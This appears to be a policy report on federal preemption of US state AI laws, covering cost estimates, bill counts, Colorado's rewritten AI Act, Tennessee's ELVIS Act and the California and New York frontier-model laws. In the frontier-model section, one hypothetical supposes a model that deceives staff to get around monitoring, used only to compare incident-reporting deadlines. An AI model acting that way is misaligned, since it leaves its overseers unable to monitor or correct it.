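| Common Sense Institute | About 40,000 Colorado jobs in 2030 | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | An assumed 1% rise in production costs in six industries |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Up to 713,000 US jobs by 2030 | Colorado's act, applied nationwide | An extension of the Colorado study |
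| ITIF | Over $1 trillion in ten years | Privacy laws in all 50 states | Past changes in industry profits |

None of these figures measures what a patchwork of AI laws costs. CCIA attributes $561 billion of its $600 billion to higher tax revenue. It takes a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and credits the whole gain to preemption. In effect, CCIA assumes that AI would add nothing to growth for ten years if state laws remained, yet it also reports that workers who use AI are already 15% more productive.

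The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts, for which CCIA assumes only that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20%. If AI's benefits grow in proportion to adoption, the same assumption would make preemption responsible for about a sixth of the tax gain, or $94 billion. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the total at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because he switched growth forecasts.

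The Common Sense Institute did study an AI law, but it assumed the 1% cost increase to show what a "minimal cost burden" could do. Its estimate of lost jobs fell to 1,480 when it modeled only the cost of complying in human resources. It drew its estimates of lost investment in developers from research on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law. It mostly left out effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination. Colorado rewrote the act before enforcement began, so nobody can check the forecast against actual costs.

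Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, but the institute's main scenario assumes a 1% rise in costs. They then apply Colorado's requirements to the whole country, which estimates the cost of one strict rule everywhere, not the cost of fifty different rules. A federal law as demanding as Colorado's would impose the same cost.

Supporters of a single standard also cite an annual cost of nearly $16,000 for small businesses in California, which covers new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on algorithms. In a survey they report, 65% of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting AI laws, and a third said they would scale back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's or California's. These answers show widespread concern, but they are predictions by owners, most of whom had not yet had to comply with such a law.

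ITIF comes closest to measuring spillover. It scored states by how many kinds of privacy restriction they had passed, added other states' restrictions to each score in proportion to those states' economic weight, and estimated how industry profits changed as the scores rose. ITIF puts the cost of California's privacy law at $78 billion a year, $32 billion of it outside California, but calls its projection rough. Its method also seems to count the same restriction in two states as two burdens, though a company that already complies with one may pay little to comply with the other. The results don't carry over directly to AI, since a law on chatbots for children affects far fewer businesses than a general privacy law.

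Without a good estimate of the costs, supporters of preemption have not yet shown the severe economic burden that NCSL's test requires, though the costs could still be large.

### Why bill counts mislead

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills introduced. Using NCSL's tracker, CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. New York legislators introduced 131 and enacted five, while Massachusetts legislators introduced 54 and enacted none. Companies have to follow only the bills that pass, so the number introduced is a better measure of legislators' interest in AI than of anyone's legal duties.

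Even the number of AI laws states have enacted depends on what counts as an AI law. For all of 2025, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144, and Brennen's center at New York University counted 159. The gap was much wider at midyear. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 22 measures passed by June 27, while the New York University center counted 121 laws enacted by July 1.

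Many of these laws require nothing of AI companies. MultiState found that 19% of the laws enacted in 2025 contained no mandates; one, in Mississippi, concerned a study task force. The largest group in *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), by the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, is 223 bills on public-sector governance. The White House would let states decide how their own agencies use AI, so many of these bills add to the count but are not part of the dispute.

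In the Brookings study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) counted 385 bills in the 2025 sessions, about a third of CCIA's total. They looked for combinations of income, age, poverty and party that accompany high or low activity. Two stood out among the most active states: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fit both.

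This gives some support to Thierer's worry about a few influential states. It is also a problem for NCSL's position, because there is less to learn from state experiments that resemble each other. But the study measures which states introduce bills, and enactment is more even between the parties. By Brennen's count, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July.

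A follow-up study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found that bills on responsible governance were the most likely to pass. States had enacted 44 of 114, or 39%. The researchers suspect that these bills mostly set up ordinary government oversight and so met little resistance. Bills to protect individuals, which are more likely to burden companies, passed least often.

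A low count of laws can also understate the burden they impose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) concedes that the vast majority of the 2025 proposals were harmless, but warns that 2026 brought many substantive ones, with several competing approaches to topics such as algorithmic pricing. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but the total burden could still have grown if more of them regulate companies directly.

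### Proposals between the two sides

History supports neither fifty separate sets of rules nor a general ban on state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that differing state laws alone have seldom led to preemption. The industry also had to form a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweighed the value of local choice. Congress usually replaced state rules with a federal one, and it rarely preempted an entire field. Fu and Phillips-Robins think AI development fits this pattern better than most uses of AI do.

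This history partly supports NCSL's demand for evidence of real conflict, but Congress has acted sooner than NCSL's conditions would allow. Only Vermont had a food-labeling law in force when Congress intervened. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to intervene is after conflicting laws start to multiply and before states become attached to them.

Car emissions law offers another model. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California seek a waiver for its own, and manufacturers found two standards manageable. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would limit compliance costs, but it would not satisfy critics who object to California's influence in particular.

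Bullock would divide authority issue by issue, with preemption no broader than the federal rules that accompany it. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers, it would displace state laws on those two subjects and leave state laws on self-driving cars in place. He prefers that preemption last about two years, so that Congress can correct its mistakes.

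Bullock praises a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who would combine federal transparency rules with three years of preemption in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is too broad because it could block harmless local laws. He admits that under his own approach, some bad state laws will take effect before Congress responds. His approach also depends on a divided Congress returning to the subject repeatedly.

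The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes limited government in state legislatures, offers a way to make state AI laws uniform without Congress. Its *State AI Policy Toolkit* contains seven model policies for states to copy. One would protect a right to own and use computing power, and another would confirm that discrimination is illegal whatever technology someone uses. A third would create a state AI office that could temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products.

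The states most likely to adopt these models already prefer light regulation, so companies would still face strict laws elsewhere. Even permissive laws can form a patchwork. Cato points out that if every state ran its own testing program, a company might need approval in each one.

### The December 2026 exchange

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, debated preemption in Washington on December 1, 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. He wanted them to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected even to a three-year preemption period, saying, "Three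 years is a lifetime in AI."

Fiefia's own Utah bill doesn't fit neatly into that division. It would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, much as the laws on frontier models do. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He may regard it as a stopgap until Congress acts, which is how he explained state legislation in general.

Schruers replied that the objective was a harmonized approach across the country, not preemption "for its own sake." He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Those requirements may truly conflict, so that a company can't satisfy both by following the stricter rule. He added that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

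An ordinary federal floor would not give Schruers what he wants, since companies would still have to track every stricter state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on the same panel, suggested that Congress match the strongest protections states have passed. States would then have less reason to go further, and courts could resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Companies would get something close to a single, strict standard.

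## What Colorado, Tennessee and California show

NCSL tracks and describes state AI laws for its members, but it does not appear to recommend Colorado's, Tennessee's or California's as models. Its case rests on states' freedom to try different laws, so one bad law does not refute it. The case would be much weaker if state laws mostly governed people outside the state, if legislatures did not correct their mistakes, or if companies could not comply with every state's laws at once.

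### Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or are a substantial factor in making important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by their systems, document known risks for their customers, and tell the attorney general if they learned that a system had probably discriminated.

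Deployers, the companies that used these systems, owed the same reasonable care. They had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year and notify people before a decision. Anyone they turned down was entitled to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of these duties.

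The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it and had never worked out which harms existing law failed to cover. Polis signed it, but in his signing letter, quoted in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, he wrote that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition and that the federal government should handle the problem and preempt state laws. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor promised almost immediately to change it. They wanted to define high-risk systems more narrowly and to replace advance disclosures with investigations after a complaint.

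That took two years. Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed in the regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when legislators agreed only to move the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026. A working group published a proposal on March 17, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that even the group's members thought the proposal needed more work, but it gave legislators a framework to negotiate from. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, appeared on May 1 and passed within two weeks, by 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that a last-minute amendment delayed the start date for most of the bill to January 1, 2027.

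Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims, including that the act is vague, violates free speech and impermissibly burdens interstate commerce. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on equal protection grounds, objecting that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. That objection would apply equally if Congress had passed the same law. Only xAI's commerce claim concerns the act's effects outside Colorado, and no judge has ruled on it.

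The suit has nonetheless kept Colorado from enforcing anything. On April 27, at the parties' request, the court barred the attorney general from even opening an investigation under the 2024 act or its replacement, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and had not filed it by mid-November.

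In December 2026, Colorado has an AI law on the books that nobody can enforce, though it is slightly unclear which law that is. The effective-date section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* seems to delay the repeal of the 2024 act until the new duties begin on January 1, so the old duties may formally have applied since June 30. This matters little in practice while the court's order lasts. The attorney general will still be unable to act on violations when the new duties begin.

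### A national employer in Colorado

The replacement drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs. Developers must still document intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

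Suppose a national retailer uses software to rank applicants for jobs in Denver and Los Angeles, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Colorado's law applies because the ranking affects who gets hired. California's own rules for automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The recruiter judges the top 20, but nobody reads the rest, so California's rules probably cover those rejections.

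California requires the retailer to give a detailed notice, including how to opt out, before it collects the data. Colorado accepts a short public notice but requires the explanation after a rejection. Neither state forbids what the other requires, so the retailer can send California's notice and Colorado's explanation to everyone, and give every rejected applicant a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. California waives the opt-out requirement for some hiring tools that assess only ability, but the retailer can offer the opt-out anyway.

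The retailer could also follow each state's rules only for jobs in that state and change nothing for its Texas applicants, so Colorado's hiring rules have little effect elsewhere. Colorado's rewrite of the 2024 act reduced the law's effect on other states as well as its burden. Under the original act, a software vendor with a duty to prevent discrimination might have changed the ranking model itself, and customers in every state would have received the new version.

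### Did Colorado's experiment correct itself?

The favorable reading is that Colorado passed a flawed law, listened to objections and fixed it before anyone paid a fine. The Colorado Technology Association and an alliance of labor and consumer groups both welcomed the result. Polis called it "a model for the rest of the country", according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. His praise is awkward support for NCSL's case, though, because he also supported a federal moratorium, as the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law* points out.

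Critics can reply that companies had to prepare for a law that never took effect. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* advises companies that built compliance programs for the 2024 act to check whether they need updating. Some of that work, such as the impact assessments, is no longer required. The total cost is unknown, though the Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a similar California rule.

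The new law may repeat the problem. In October, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and that final rules would arrive shortly before the deadline. He asked for at least 12 months. The attorney general's office offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but that offer does not bind it later.

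The delay also hurt applicants and tenants, who spent those two years without the promised protections. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative who voted for the replacement, said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from opaque systems.

Both readings are fair, but neither describes an experiment in Brandeis's sense. Colorado is good evidence that a state can retreat from a mistake, but not that states learn from outcomes, because it changed its law in response to objections and forecasts, before it had any results. Nobody learned whether yearly impact assessments reduce discrimination, which is what another state would most want to know. The replacement law will not provide much more evidence. Starting in 2028, the attorney general must report each January on enforcement actions and on the chances companies got to fix violations. That requirement expires on January 1, 2030,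 after only two reports, and neither has to measure discrimination. Legislators budgeted $46,190 and less than half a position for the law's first year.

### Voices and likenesses in Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) passed both chambers unanimously and took effect in July 2024. Tennessee already gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. The act added their voice, which it defines to include a simulation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It therefore covers an AI imitation of a singer even if the imitation contains no recording of her.

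Advertisers who knowingly use someone's voice or likeness without consent are liable, as is anyone who makes it available to the public knowing that the person did not authorize it. A company is also liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. That provision would cover an app sold for imitating one star, but probably not a general music generator. Both performers and record companies that have exclusive contracts with them can sue. The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news reporting and parody.

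California passed two narrower laws later in 2024. One limits contract terms that let a studio use a digital replica in place of work a performer would have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The other law requires consent from a dead performer's estate before anyone uses the performer's digital replica in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as satire and documentaries.

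A company that sells songs nationwide in the imitated voices of famous singers would face different rules in Tennessee and California. Tennessee protects a voice for ten years after death, and then for as long as someone keeps using the right commercially. California protects it for 70 years after death, so a Californian singer who died 30 years ago would still be covered. The company can comply with both laws by getting permission from every living singer and, for 70 years after a singer's death, from the estate. It can also write all its contracts to California's standard. The rules do not contradict each other, because no state requires anyone to publish an unauthorized imitation.

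However, their effects cross state lines. A song released online reaches Tennessee even if the company has no office there, and the company may find it easier to withdraw the song everywhere than to block it in one state. Listeners elsewhere could then lose a recording that is legal where they live. Thierer makes a similar complaint about large states, though Tennessee is not especially large.

Illinois also extended its publicity law to digital replicas in 2024, and Arkansas changed its own to cover AI imitations in 2025. This looks like states learning from each other, although they might have passed similar laws anyway because they faced the same fake songs.

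In Congress, the NO FAKES Act, which Tennessee's Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsored, would create a national right against unauthorized digital replicas. The 2025 version would preempt many state claims about replicas, but not those that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive, while states that acted later could lose some of their protections. Blackburn helped defeat the AI moratorium that year. She withdrew from a compromise with Ted Cruz because she thought its savings clause might not protect performers and children.

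### Frontier models in California and New York

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) recounts that the bill would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom asked academics and other experts for advice, and a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, a frontier-model law that relies mainly on transparency.

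The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law protects whistleblowers, and it does not require the state's approval before a release.

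New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The AI Law Tracker lists the act's start date as January 1, 2027.

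| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

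Suppose a large developer finds in 2027 that one of its models has deceived staff to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If nobody is in immediate danger, California allows 15 days to report it and New York allows 72 hours. The developer can report to both states within 72 hours and add details later. If lives are at risk, it can alert both within 24 hours. The two laws don't conflict, because a report that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one.

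The duplication costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Congress could therefore reduce the duplication without preempting California's law.

More states are adding requirements. Illinois's bill requires outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own policies, according to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an Associated Press report. Governor JB Pritzker has since signed the bill, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Chinese-language report. Mills reports that California passed a law in 2026 under which the state will certify organizations to verify companies' safety claims. If Illinois rejected an auditor that California had certified,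 a developer might need two audits of the same model. It could still comply with both states' laws, but at a higher cost.

### What states learned from each other

Levy's main finding, in June 2026, was that state lawmakers had moved from wide-ranging AI bills to more targeted ones. Governors had vetoed or derailed many of the earlier bills because they considered them too onerous for the industry. Colorado's rewrite fits this pattern, as does Connecticut's 2026 law, which requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they are interacting with AI in employment-related systems. Other states had watched Colorado for a possible blueprint, Axios reports, but its experience was mostly a political warning.

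The frontier laws are better evidence of learning, because New York and Illinois both copied specific provisions from California's SB 53. Rumage (2025), in *Trump Wants to Stop AI Regulation. These States Have Other Ideas*, described SB 53 as part of a potential blueprint for national standards. Congress has used it as one in the draft Great American AI Act, which had the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines but might also have preempted SB 53. But New York agreed to its rewrite before SB 53 had taken effect, so it copied a political settlement before it could know whether the law worked.

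Federal pressure also explains part of the shift. Levy reports that a Utah bill modeled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it. Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier-model bill after White House intervention, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Missouri's AI liability bill drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband money. When a state drops a bill for fear of losing money, neither it nor other states find out whether the bill was bad.

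### NCSL's conditions applied

None of these laws has caused the widespread, serious conflicts that NCSL's first condition for preemption requires. In each example, the company can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to imposing a heavy burden, but the state removed most of that burden without help from Congress.

Hiring notices in Denver do not meet the second condition, that action be necessary for a compelling national interest. Digital replicas might, since music and film have national markets, but uniformity there seems more desirable than necessary. The case is strongest for frontier models, because a catastrophe would affect people outside California. That is a reason for Congress to set rules for them, but it does not mean Congress must forbid stricter state rules.

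Preemption also fails the third condition because it is not the only reasonable solution. A federal floor could protect people in states without a law, and a shared reporting system could spare developers duplicate filings. Neither would satisfy a company that objects to the strictest rule itself. Under NCSL's test, that objection carries little weight as long as compliance is possible, so a single state could impose an expensive rule on a national product for years without justifying preemption.

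Colorado's new chatbot law, which also starts on January 1, is a better candidate for a true conflict. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the law requires operators to estimate users' ages, a requirement similar to the age checks in Schruers's example. If another state prohibited collecting the necessary data, a company could still run its service differently in each state, as long as it could reliably tell where users were. If it could not, Congress would have a good reason to preempt one of the two requirements, but not state AI law in general.
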